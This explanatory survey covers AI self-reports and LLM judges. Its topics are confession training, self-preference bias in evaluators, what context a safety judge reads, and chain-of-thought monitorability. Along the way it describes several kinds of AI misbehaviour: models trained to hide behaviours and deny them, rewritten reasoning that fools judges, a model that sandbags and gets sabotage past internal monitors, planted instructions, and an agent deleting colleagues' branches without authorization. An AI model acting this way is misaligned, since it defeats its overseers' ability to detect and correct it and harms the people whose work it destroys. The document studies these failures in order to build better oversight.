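Asking the subject may provide information that a transcript leaves out. The log of the branch deletion shows the command, but it may not show whether the agent noticed that the list included colleagues' work, or whether it guessed what "old" meant and went ahead. A judge has to infer this from the text, while the subject might still have access to at least some of the processing behind the action. Martorell and Bianchi cite two findings that suggest this is possible. Models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their internal activity, and they can predict some of their own behaviour better than other models can.

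Having access to such information doesn't guarantee an honest report of it, so Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to report on itself. They called the reports confessions and published the method in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, they used a version of GPT-5 Thinking and stress tests designed to provoke scheming, hacking and ignored instructions. The procedure has four steps:

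1. The model answers the user's request in the ordinary way.
2. A system message then asks it for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have satisfied, assesses how well it satisfied them, and notes anything ambiguous or uncertain.
4. A reward model, which supplies the scores used in training, reads the request, the answer and the confession, and scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.

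In the training that *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes, the researchers sometimes rewarded the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and otherwise rewarded only the confession. An admission therefore never reduces the model's reward for its answer.

Rewarding the answer and the confession separately lets training favour honesty. Suppose an answer that secretly breaks a rule earns 1 point and an honest confession earns another. If the trainers took back the point for the answer whenever the model admitted the breach, the model would earn 1 point whether it confessed or not, so training would not favour honesty. With separate rewards, it earns 2 points if it confesses and 1 if it conceals the breach. The OpenAI researchers, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can report itself and still keep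 its reward for the original act.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that labels showing whether the model actually broke an instruction are often unavailable, so the training does not depend on them. It rewards a structured account, backed by evidence, of what the model believes it did. Early results also showed that confessions still worked when the model had produced its answer without any written reasoning. An outside judge that relies on reading the subject's reasoning would have nothing to read.

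*Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the main result as a low false negative rate, meaning the model seldom misbehaved without confessing. It also describes related work in which models learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and then, without further training, admitted to hidden objectives in adversarial tests. Other researchers have trained agents to flag their own misbehaviour as they work, which left fewer harmful actions undetected than using outside monitors of matched capability.

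These results count against the view that a separate judge always detects more than the subject can report, but they apply to models trained to confess, and that training has weaknesses. A reward model has to assess whether each confession is accurate, so the method depends on a judge during training even if it needs none afterwards. OpenAI argues that a model is less likely to exploit a reward for honesty alone than the usual reward for a good answer. In a separate experiment, OpenAI researchers used synthetic documents to teach a model either that its grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while the company's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. The model's honesty in later tests depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. A model that confesses because it expects a reward for confessing might stop if it came to believe that graders rewarded something else.

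Developers can also train a model not to confess. *AuditBench* (2026) describes versions of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret geopolitical loyalties. Further training against confessing made the models admit the behaviour less often when prompted. A low confession rate may therefore mean that a model has little to confess or that its training discouraged it from confessing, and a designer can't tell which from the rate alone.

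Confession training also changes the model being studied, and a fork doesn't protect against that because the change is in the model's weights. *Split Personality Training* objects that confessions train the same weights the model uses for ordinary work, which could in theory reduce its performance. It instead puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is active only while the model writes its report. The adapter is off while the model does its work, so training it can't affect that work.

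### False confessions

A designer needs to know the false positive rate as well as the false negative rate, because a model that confessed to everything would have a false negative rate of zero. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned ordinary models about traits that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four of the traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on seven or eight of 40 questions per trait (17.5% to 20%). Two Qwen models falsely confessed on at most one of 40 questions per trait.

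A model with no hidden behaviours may still confess to some when asked a question such as "what are you hiding?", and the false confession can be detailed enough to convince a reader. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports a false confession from a control model, which researchers had trained on the outputs of a harmless teacher. The control model described specific goals that sounded misaligned, generally about maximising engagement and data, and the wording of the question largely determined the details. In the same paper, confession rates for models that did have hidden behaviours varied greatly with the behaviour and the prompt.

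A designer can check many of an agent's admissions against the record of a completed run. If the branch agent reports that it deleted branches without confirming who owned them, the tool calls will show whether it did. Denials are harder to check, especially denials of knowledge or intent. A judge or a person can therefore use admissions as leads to follow up, but has little reason to skip the check when the agent denies something.

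### Untrained models describe AI assistants in general

Most designers who ask a model about itself have not trained it to confess. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how much an ordinary model's self-description reveals about that model. They ran 12 model configurations from six developers through nine evaluations, including tests of sycophancy, bias, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), lying under pressure and agents' policy violations. Each evaluation had many conditions. For sycophancy, each condition was a school or university subject, and the measured rate was how often the model abandoned a correct answer in that subject when the user pushed back. Each model then predicted its own rate for each condition, and they correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

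| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, with its own measured record on other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
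| Average of what the other models predicted about themselves, with the same questions | 0.35 |
| Average of the other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself instead of asking a generic question did not. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. Blandfort and Pawar infer that the models draw on a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about such assistants.

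This would be unremarkable if all models behaved alike, because there would then be nothing individual to report. To check, the researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation in each evaluation was specific to the model:

Model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' average behaviour ÷ highest correlation that measurement noise allows)²

If a model's behaviour correlates at 0.6 with the average of the others and noise caps any correlation at 0.9, the share of its variation, excluding noise, that the average doesn't explain is 1 − (0.6/0.9)², or 0.56. The estimates ran from about 0.04 for general capability, where models find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 for agents' policy violations. So in some of the evaluations, much of a model's behaviour was specific to it, but its answers about itself revealed little of this.

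Models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent. On the six evaluations in which a high rate is bad, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and nine points lower when they had the exact questions. On a test of dangerous tool use under pressure, direct self-reports were 42 points below the measured rates on average. Asking about AI agents in general removed much of this bias without making the predictions less accurate, so a designer who has to ask should prefer the generic question.

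Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations that allowed the comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro than for smaller models. The confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest gain is still possible. Training four models on records of their own behaviour improved some predictions, but it also changed the behaviour, so a model's self-reports could end up describing how it behaved before the training. The gains did not carry over broadly to other evaluations or kinds of question. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) likewise found an inconsistent relationship between models' self-ratings and their choices in test situations. For several traits, higher self-ratings generally went with less of the behaviour.

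These findings are compatible with the results on confessions, because the models had a different task. Blandfort and Pawar asked for rates across many situations, most of which the model had never been in. They suggest that no single step of a model's computation contains such a rate, so the model may have nothing to look up. A confession concerns one piece of work that is still in the model's context. In the branch case, "would you delete shared branches without asking?" tends to get a generic and flattering answer, while the answer to "which of your instructions did you not follow in this run?" can be found in the conversation. However, the evidence on self-attribution bias suggests that an untrained model often won't give that answer honestly.

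### Predicting a judge's grade in advance

A model could also estimate how well it will do before it starts, which would let a small model pass difficult requests to a larger one. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to predict how a judge would grade their answers before writing them. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, graded answers as "great", "ok" or "bad" on five sets of questions covering medicine, general facts, competition mathematics, scientific programming and academic subjects. It read all the models' answers to a question together, with a reference answer where one existed.

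Without help, the smaller models typically predicted their grades no better than random guessing, and some did worse. Reasoning models were often better, but accuracy varied widely across question sets. Giving each model a "report card" with its most common past grade on each set improved prediction accuracy by an average of up to 55%. Training four small models on examples labelled with the judge's actual grades improved it by an average of up to 52%. Neither method helped reliably on scientific programming.

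The improvement need not reflect self-knowledge. Suppose 70% of a model's answers to competition mathematics were graded "bad". If the model identifies a new question as competition mathematics and repeats "bad" from its report card, it will be right about 70% of the time without using any information about the question beyond its topic. Another model with the same report card could do the same. Similarly, in the tests by Blandfort and Pawar, an outside model made better use of a subject's record than the subject did. Predicting from the report card may be good enough for choosing which requests to pass on. Ashley and colleagues were also predicting one judge's opinion, so a model that learns to predict it well learns the judge's mistakes along with its standards.

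## Biases that remain when the judge has its own context

A judge in a fresh context never sees the conversation in which the subject did its work, but its training can still bias its grades. If the judge and the subject are the same model, the judge may recognise the text as its own, find it easy to predict, or share the mistaken belief that caused the subject's error. These effects depend on the text's content and style, whereas self-attribution bias depends on the text's position in the conversation. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's work higher than the work deserves. Researchers disagree about how much of the measured self-preference is genuine.

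### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and among the trained models, those that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. The researchers acknowledge that this correlation does not prove causation. Llama 2 also reversed its preference in 89% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the summaries.

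A model can also favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggested that judges prefer text with low perplexity, meaning text that the model finds predictable, and a model's own text usually is. They compared judges with human voters on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers:

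Bias = (share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer, when humans did too) − (share in which it picks the other answer, when humans did too)

As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with humans in 94.5% of the pairs where humans preferred GPT-4's own answer and 42.5% of those where they preferred the other answer, a bias of 0.52. But humans preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, so a judge that simply favoured the style of the usually stronger chatbot would show a similar imbalance. Most of the open models the researchers tested favoured predictable text more than humans did, whether or not the models had written it themselves. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so they never tested whether this preference explains the largest bias they found.

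Later results are better explained by familiarity than by recognition. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied four families of open models and had no judge grade its own output. The judges still favoured models from their own family, and they assigned each token of those models' text about twice the probability of a token of other text. Controlling for this predictability reduced the coefficient for same-family bias by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes the bias, because good text may also be easier to predict.

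Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer does little to reduce a judge's self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) showed eight judges the same medical answers with and without the models' names. Self-preference was about 8% weaker with the names visible.

### Telling favour from quality

The obvious measure is how often a judge ranks its own answer above a competitor's, but a model that writes better answers should do this more often. A fairer measure keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge:

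Self-preference = the model's score for its own answer − the mean of the outside judges' scores for the same answer

Suppose three models each answer a question and then score all three answers out of ten:

| Judge | A's answer | B's answer | C's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Self-preference | 9 − 8 = +1 | 7 − 7 = 0 | 6 − 5 = +1 |

Model A ranks its own answer above both competitors and model C ranks its own below both, so their win rates are 100% and 0%. But each adds one point to its own answer, so measuring bias by win rate would wrongly suggest that only A is biased.

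The formula makes a strict judge look modest. If A subtracts two points from every score, it gives its own answer 7, and its self-preference becomes −1. The correction is to compare A's scores for B's and C's answers with the scores B and C give each other. A's are two points lower, and adding those two points back restores the +1.

In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did on a five-point scale, but ranked them 2.22 places higher. Ansari and colleagues therefore prefer ranks, which do not depend on how strictly a judge scores.

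Differences in rank can understate self-preference, though, because a model whose answers already rank near the top has little room to move them up. Outside judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 on average. Opus ranked them 0.97 places higher and could hardly have moved them further. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers 2.94 places higher than outside judges did, moving them from about 4.7 to about 1.7.

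Differences in answer quality can also look like self-preference when judges compare pairs of answers. When Awuni and colleagues compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen appeared to favour itself by 16 percentage points and Yi not at all. But this measure mostly tracked which family wrote better answers, with a correlation of 0.95. When they instead compared different judges' support for the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi each supported their own family 7.6 points more than other judges did.

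### How large the effect is

In the medical study, one of the more recent measurements, eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. All eight favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The effect was still 1.26 places when the models ranked answers to a sample of 100 questions without the scoring criteria. In 200 simulated consultations it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges read. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the only outside rankings came from other models.

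Models can favour their own answers even when they grade against a reference answer. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) had eleven open models answer questions about images, then had all eleven judge whether each final answer matched the reference, for a total of 1.74 million gradings of 158,400 conversations. After allowing for each model's ability and each judge's leniency, every model still favoured itself, by 2.6 points on average. The smallest model, which was also the least accurate when shown the whole image, favoured itself by 12.9 points. Self-grading therefore helped the weakest model most, which makes a benchmark worse at separating weak models from strong ones.

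To separate favour towards a judge's own text from favour towards its relatives, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models, which also served as the judges. They then fitted an equation that also adjusts for the quality being rated, such as helpfulness. Without that term, it is:

Judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + own-model bonus + family bonus + error

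The family bonus applies only to other models in the judge's family. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave positive bonuses to both themselves and their families. Two older Claude models gave themselves almost no bonus, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

The sensitivity term matters because some judges barely distinguish good answers from bad. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models score their own and one another's answers on MT-Bench, the two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues used. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers 8.02 out of ten, while the other four judges gave them an average of 6.91. The simple formula puts its self-preference at +1.11. But Qwen gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them between 5.99 and 8.68. A judge that gives every model about 8 will overrate its own answers if they are poor, but it will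 also overrate poor answers from other models.

### The case that most self-preference is something else

Strong models often favour their own answers because those answers are correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested eleven judges on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. Among pairs of mathematics answers with exactly one correct answer, the largest Qwen2.5 model was right about 97% of the time when it favoured its own.

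The same model backed its own answer in 86% of the pairs where that answer was wrong and the other was right. Both figures can be true because the model was seldom wrong. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs and wrong in the other four. If it always backs its correct answers and backs 86% of its wrong ones, about 97% of its verdicts for itself are correct. A judge can therefore have a high average while missing most of the mistakes it is needed to catch.

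Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even these failures say little about favouritism. A model that could not solve a problem may be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the opposing answer unchanged:

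Excess self-preference = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer)

On open-ended tasks, "wrong" meant the answer that independent judge models considered worse. Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, on 37,448 pairs, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. About half the individual results lost statistical significance. The effect reversed on news summaries, the task on which the recognition account was based. In one set, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an average vote probability of 49%, compared with 67% for other models' inferior summaries.

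The remaining bias is concentrated in larger models, which designers are more likely to choose as judges. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 65%, 23 percentage points above the control. This estimate is based on only 58 questions because strong models make few mistakes. The control may also subtract too much. If the replacement answer comes from a model in the judge's family, the control removes any bias towards that family along with the effect of incompetence.

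Incompetence does not explain the medical results well either. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average. This would look like self-preference in the two Qwen models, whose answers outside judges put near the bottom. Outside judges placed GPT-5.6 Terra's answers at about 3.7, so random ranking would make Terra look self-critical, but Terra placed its own answers at about 1.4. Random ranking could explain less than a fifth of a place in Sol's bias. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so there could be a small excess in older models on checkable questions and a large one in newer models on medical advice.

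The remedy for a wrong verdict depends on its cause. If the judge approves bad work because it cannot recognise the flaws, an equally weak judge from another company will approve it too, and the designer needs a more capable judge, a reference answer or a software test. It is unclear whether longer reasoning before the verdict helps. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent results once they applied their control, with self-preference increasing in some Qwen models.

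### Shared errors and shared training data

Judges can agree with a subject's mistakes without favouring its text. Because even models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found, adding judges helps less than their number suggests. When n judges have equally large errors and every pair has correlation r, averaging them is worth this many independent judges:

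Effective judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 provide as much information as two independent judges, and at a correlation of 0.2 they provide as much as about three and a half. Awuni and colleagues cite work by Kohli (2026) in which correlated errors also reduced the effective diversity of panels.

A related problem, preference leakage, arises when the judge or a related model wrote some of the subject's training data. The subject learns the judge's patterns, and the judge then scores them higher. Awuni and colleagues attribute the idea to Li and colleagues (2026). Developers often train smaller models on text from larger ones, so a subject and a judge from different companies can resemble each other. A designer who checks only the model families' names will miss the connection, and developers do not always disclose where their training text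 came from.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer indirect evidence in *Beyond the Surface* that shared training data matters. When they trained two different models on the same data, both showed less self-preference in comparisons with each other. This may be because the models came to write alike, which would leave less for either to prefer. Both might then still favor the pair's writing over that of a third model with different training. The experiment compared only the pair, so it cannot rule this out.

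### What the remedies gain and cost

A judge from another family avoids directly favouring the subject, a bias that Awuni and colleagues put at 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points in their comparisons. The new judge has its own leniency, so the designer has to reset any threshold. It may also be a worse judge. In the same experiment, Gemma changed its verdict in 78.8% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, while a judge choosing at random would have done so in half. Gemma was mostly picking whichever answer came first. Replacing a capable judge from the subject's family with an unrelated one like this would introduce a much larger fault than the modest bias it removed.

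Using several judges reduces the errors that they do not share. On 400 conversations, a majority vote of the eleven judges tested by Teja and colleagues agreed with human verdicts 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. The vote therefore removed nearly half of the best judge's disagreements with humans, but took eleven times as many calls. A panel also dilutes self-preference without removing it. If one of five judges adds a point to its own model's work, the average rises by 0.2. The choice of judges can still change the result. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, panels in which one judge was related to one of the two competitors gave a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

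Rotation obtains some of a panel's benefit for the price of one judge. Zhu and colleagues treat each judge as having a fixed offset, which is how far its average score lies above or below the panel's. More questions do not remove that offset. If a designer picks K judges at random from a panel of N, and σ² is the variance of their offsets, the offsets contribute this much to the variance of a benchmark score:

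(σ² ÷ K) × (N − K) ÷ (N − 1)

A single judge's average score can differ from the full panel's, and the mean square of this offset, σ², stays the same however many questions the benchmark contains. For answers by Llama 3.3 70B on MT-Bench, σ² was 0.50, so the offset was typically about 0.7 points out of ten. Rotation assigns the judges in turn, so that each scores equally many answers and the offsets cancel. Zhu and colleagues compared four ways to allocate five judge calls per question. They repeatedly drew samples from their stored scores and counted how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice.

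| Use of five calls per question | Draws with a different top model |
|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 51.3% |
| A randomly chosen judge scores each of five answers | 32.8% |
| Five judges score one answer | 27.2% |
| Five judges take turns over five answers | 20.0% |

On a second benchmark, of conversations about mental health, using a single judge changed which model ranked first in 20% of draws, while the three methods with several judges never did. Rotation cannot remove a bias that the whole panel shares. In this design, the panel's average also includes each model's score for itself. Without those scores, a different set of judges would grade each model, so differences in strictness would no longer cancel.

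Rotating judges works better for ranking models than for monitoring an agent. If five judges take turns over the branch-cleaning agent's 50 turns, their offsets cancel in the run's average score, but only one judge scores the deletion. If that judge is the most lenient of the five, the deletion may go through.

Paraphrasing the work before judging it directly targets the judge's familiarity with its own style. *Beyond the Surface* measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gave its own answers minus the win rate a group of outside models gave them. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both competitors' answers in one "attractive" style, the gap fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for the base model Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the base model Llama-3.1-70B.

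Paraphrasing requires another model to read and rewrite everything the judge will see, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. The paraphrasing model may also drop a detail or soften an admission, and judges from the same model family may score its style higher. Paraphrasing is least useful for an agent's tool calls, because the exact command shows whether the agent deleted a local branch or one on the shared server, and rewording it could destroy that evidence.

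## What the judge is allowed to read

A judge in a fresh context reads only what the designer gives it. That can be the whole transcript, or a version without the agent's prose, reasoning or tool results. Each part is evidence, but can also lead the judge to the wrong verdict.

| Part of the transcript | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | What the user requested, allowed and ruled out | The judge may stretch a vague request to cover an action the user never considered |
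| The agent's explanations | Claims to check, and admissions | The judge may accept a confident justification as evidence |
| The agent's reasoning | Intentions, doubts and knowledge that the actions don't show | A mistaken argument may convince the judge, and innocent reasoning may reassure it too much |
| Tool calls | Exactly what the agent did or tried to do | A command may not show who owns its target or how much the target matters |
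| Tool results | What happened, and what the agent had learned before it acted | Files and web pages may contain hostile instructions, and long outputs may bury the relevant line |
| Earlier verdicts | Repeated attempts at something the judge refused | The judge may treat one past approval as permission for the next action |

### Auto mode's choice of input

The judge in Claude Code's auto mode decides whether to block an action before it runs. In the design Anthropic first described, the judge reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program removes even the short descriptions the agent attaches to its commands, because the agent could use them to claim, for example, that the user had already implicitly approved the action.

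Anthropic also tried two other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results lowered performance, which Anthropic attributes to a longer transcript and to the agent's framing of events. A judge that read only the tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either alternative, and the test set was small. It also added the messages and the results together, so the comparison can't show which of them lowered performance.

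The branch deletion shows why the user's messages matter. Suppose the programmer writes "clean up old branches" in one run, and in another names six branches on the server and asks the agent to delete them. The agent issues the same delete command in both. These are the verdicts one would expect from a competent judge, not measured results:

| What the judge reads | After the vague request | After the request that names the branches |
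|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | Block | Block |
| User messages and tool calls | Block | Allow |
| The whole transcript | Block or allow | Allow |

A judge that reads only the tool calls can't distinguish the two runs, so it has to block both or allow both. If it also reads the user's messages, it can see that the programmer chose the targets in one run and the agent chose them in the other. Reading the whole transcript could make it more or less likely to block the run with the vague request. A branch list that shows a colleague's work from yesterday strengthens the case for blocking, while the agent's remark that the branches look abandoned weakens it.

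### What the judge loses without tool results

Anthropic argues that its judge rarely needs tool results. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent follows it. The judge does not receive the file, but it can still block the upload because the user did not ask for the passwords to be sent.

The judge can't see where the agent got the values it looked up. If a user says "cancel my job", the agent may query a shared computing cluster and then cancel job abc123. The judge can't tell whether the agent found that ID in the query's results or made it up, or whose job it is. A cautious judge will block the command, which is a false alarm if the query returned exactly one job and it belonged to the user. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against planted instructions.

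Sometimes the agent can put the missing value where the judge will read it. Anthropic's current documentation describes a rule for commands that delete a whole folder whose path is given by a shell variable, a named placeholder for a value. The judge blocks the command if the conversation it reads never assigns the variable a value. The agent can then run the command again with the folder's actual path written out. This wouldn't help with the job, because writing out the job's number doesn't show who owns it.

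Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a codebase, Claude Code now checks for such changes itself and reports the result to the judge. The judge also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent, but no longer receives read-only calls such as file searches.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, attacked an earlier version of the judge by inserting synthetic harmful actions into real coding runs. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic responded mainly by giving the judge more context, such as whether a repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic had also added rules about sharing data, so the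 extra context may not account for all of the improvement.

This improvement is consistent with the earlier comparison, in which more text made the judge worse. Full tool results can be long, and outsiders may have written them, but a check for unsaved changes adds only a few lines that the program obtained itself. For the branch deletion, the program could look up who last changed each branch and whether the main codebase already contains that work. The judge would then have the information it needs from the branch list without reading the agent's account of it.

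OpenAI made a different choice for Codex, its coding agent. When Codex wants to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work without approval, a separate reviewer decides whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that this reviewer reads user messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, such as looking up who owns a job, though it rarely does.

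Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this reviewer, despite reading tool outputs, refused 99.3% of synthetic actions prompted by planted instructions in three categories of attack, including the theft of secrets. With other categories included, such as destructive deletions, the figure was 90.2%, although the researchers considered many of the additional misses too minor to block. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of synthetic actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions. Testers still found ways to mislead it into approving commands without the user's approval. Anthropic used different test cases, so these figures can't show which design is better.

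### When the judge needs the original request

In Song's document-review experiment, fresh reviewers who saw the original request found fewer errors of each of the five planted types, including omissions, than those who saw only the item. But Anthropic found that a judge without the user's messages blocks too much.

Song's reviewers looked for mistakes such as wrong facts, contradictions and bugs, many of which are mistakes whatever the user asked for. Auto mode's judge has to decide whether the user authorised an action, which by definition depends on the request. A judge needs to see the request if the same work could be acceptable after one request and unacceptable after another. This applies to some reviews of finished work too, such as checking whether a program has every feature the customer ordered.

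The user's request can still mislead a judge that needs to read it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who writes "Clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a proposed set of code changes, and has not mentioned a force-push, which can overwrite work on the server. In other cases, the judge relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic's engineers tried to fix this by changing the judge's instructions, but every fix they found did more harm than good.

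The documentation now tells users that an approval has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough without the branch name. An approval normally covers one action, unless the user makes it a standing permission.

A message in the user's position may not come from the user. When an agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, the second agent receives the instruction as a user message. If the first agent decided by itself to delete shared branches, the deletion would look authorised in the second agent's transcript. Auto mode therefore also judges the instruction when the first agent issues it, while it can still compare the instruction with the user's own words.

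### The case for showing the judge the reasoning

An agent's reasoning can reveal an intention that its actions hide. Suppose the branch agent writes to itself, "Some of these belong to other people, but the user wants a short list." An honest misunderstanding would produce the same delete command, but the designer would want to respond to it differently. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that models often state their misbehaviour openly in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they act or answer. Examples include exploiting flaws in how training scores them and obeying planted instructions. The paper does not settle how much of this openness comes from models needing to write their reasoning down and how much from a habit they could lose.

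The reasoning also has to be usable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose two measures. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. They used a language model as the grader, and several leading models of the time scored well on both measures when given difficult tests. They say the measures describe ordinary behaviour and can't replace tests in which a model deliberately tries to evade its monitor.

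In some experiments, judges miss much more when they can't read the reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. Monitors that saw only the models' actions detected far less than monitors that saw only the reasoning or all the messages. In several examples from a small model, the reasoning mentioned a hint in the prompt but the final answer left it out. The "action" here was a written answer, which can leave out what influenced it more easily than a delete command can leave out what it deletes. The researchers selected these examples, and the model did not consistently behave this way.

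### The case against

Reading an agent's reasoning can also lead a judge to accept bad work. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote agents' reasoning in 800 runs of web tasks but kept every action and observation. The rewritten reasoning raised the judges' false positive rates by up to 90%. A false positive here is a failed run that the judge marks as a success, so it corresponds to a miss by a safety monitor. Invented signs of progress misled the judges more than changes of style did. Changing the judges' instructions and giving them more computation reduced the problem but did not remove it.

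These judges could have checked the claims against the record, so supplying evidence alongside the reasoning is not enough. Judges also struggled to use source material in an older benchmark, *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which gave 20 models a source text and two answers based on it. OpenAI's o1, the best of them, consistently chose the better answer in only 55.3% of pairs. Current models may do better, but a designer should test whether the judge uses the evidence it receives.

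*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that rationalised or biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to deceive it. The branch agent may sincerely conclude that the branches are abandoned, and a judge that follows its argument may make the same mistake. But a judge that can't see the reasoning may still misread the actions. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes judges that favour longer runs, fail to notice calls to tools that don't exist, and overlook wrong values in tool calls. In the branch agent's case, a wrong value could make a call act on a shared branch instead of a local one.

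### Why reasoning has become weaker evidence

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. It stresses that the findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra violated fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall.

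OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures this control. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra controlled it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI also compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions and their results, or everything. Even the monitors that read everything did worse on Astra, with "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for Sol, according to a passage from OpenAI quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions still work reliably in practice. Both statements can be true if detection fell from a high level.

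OpenAI's monitors still read the full record of Astra's runs, including its reasoning. A plan to cause harm in that reasoning remains strong evidence, but finding nothing suspicious is less reassuring than it would have been for Sol. A designer can account for this by letting the reasoning raise a risk score but never lower it.

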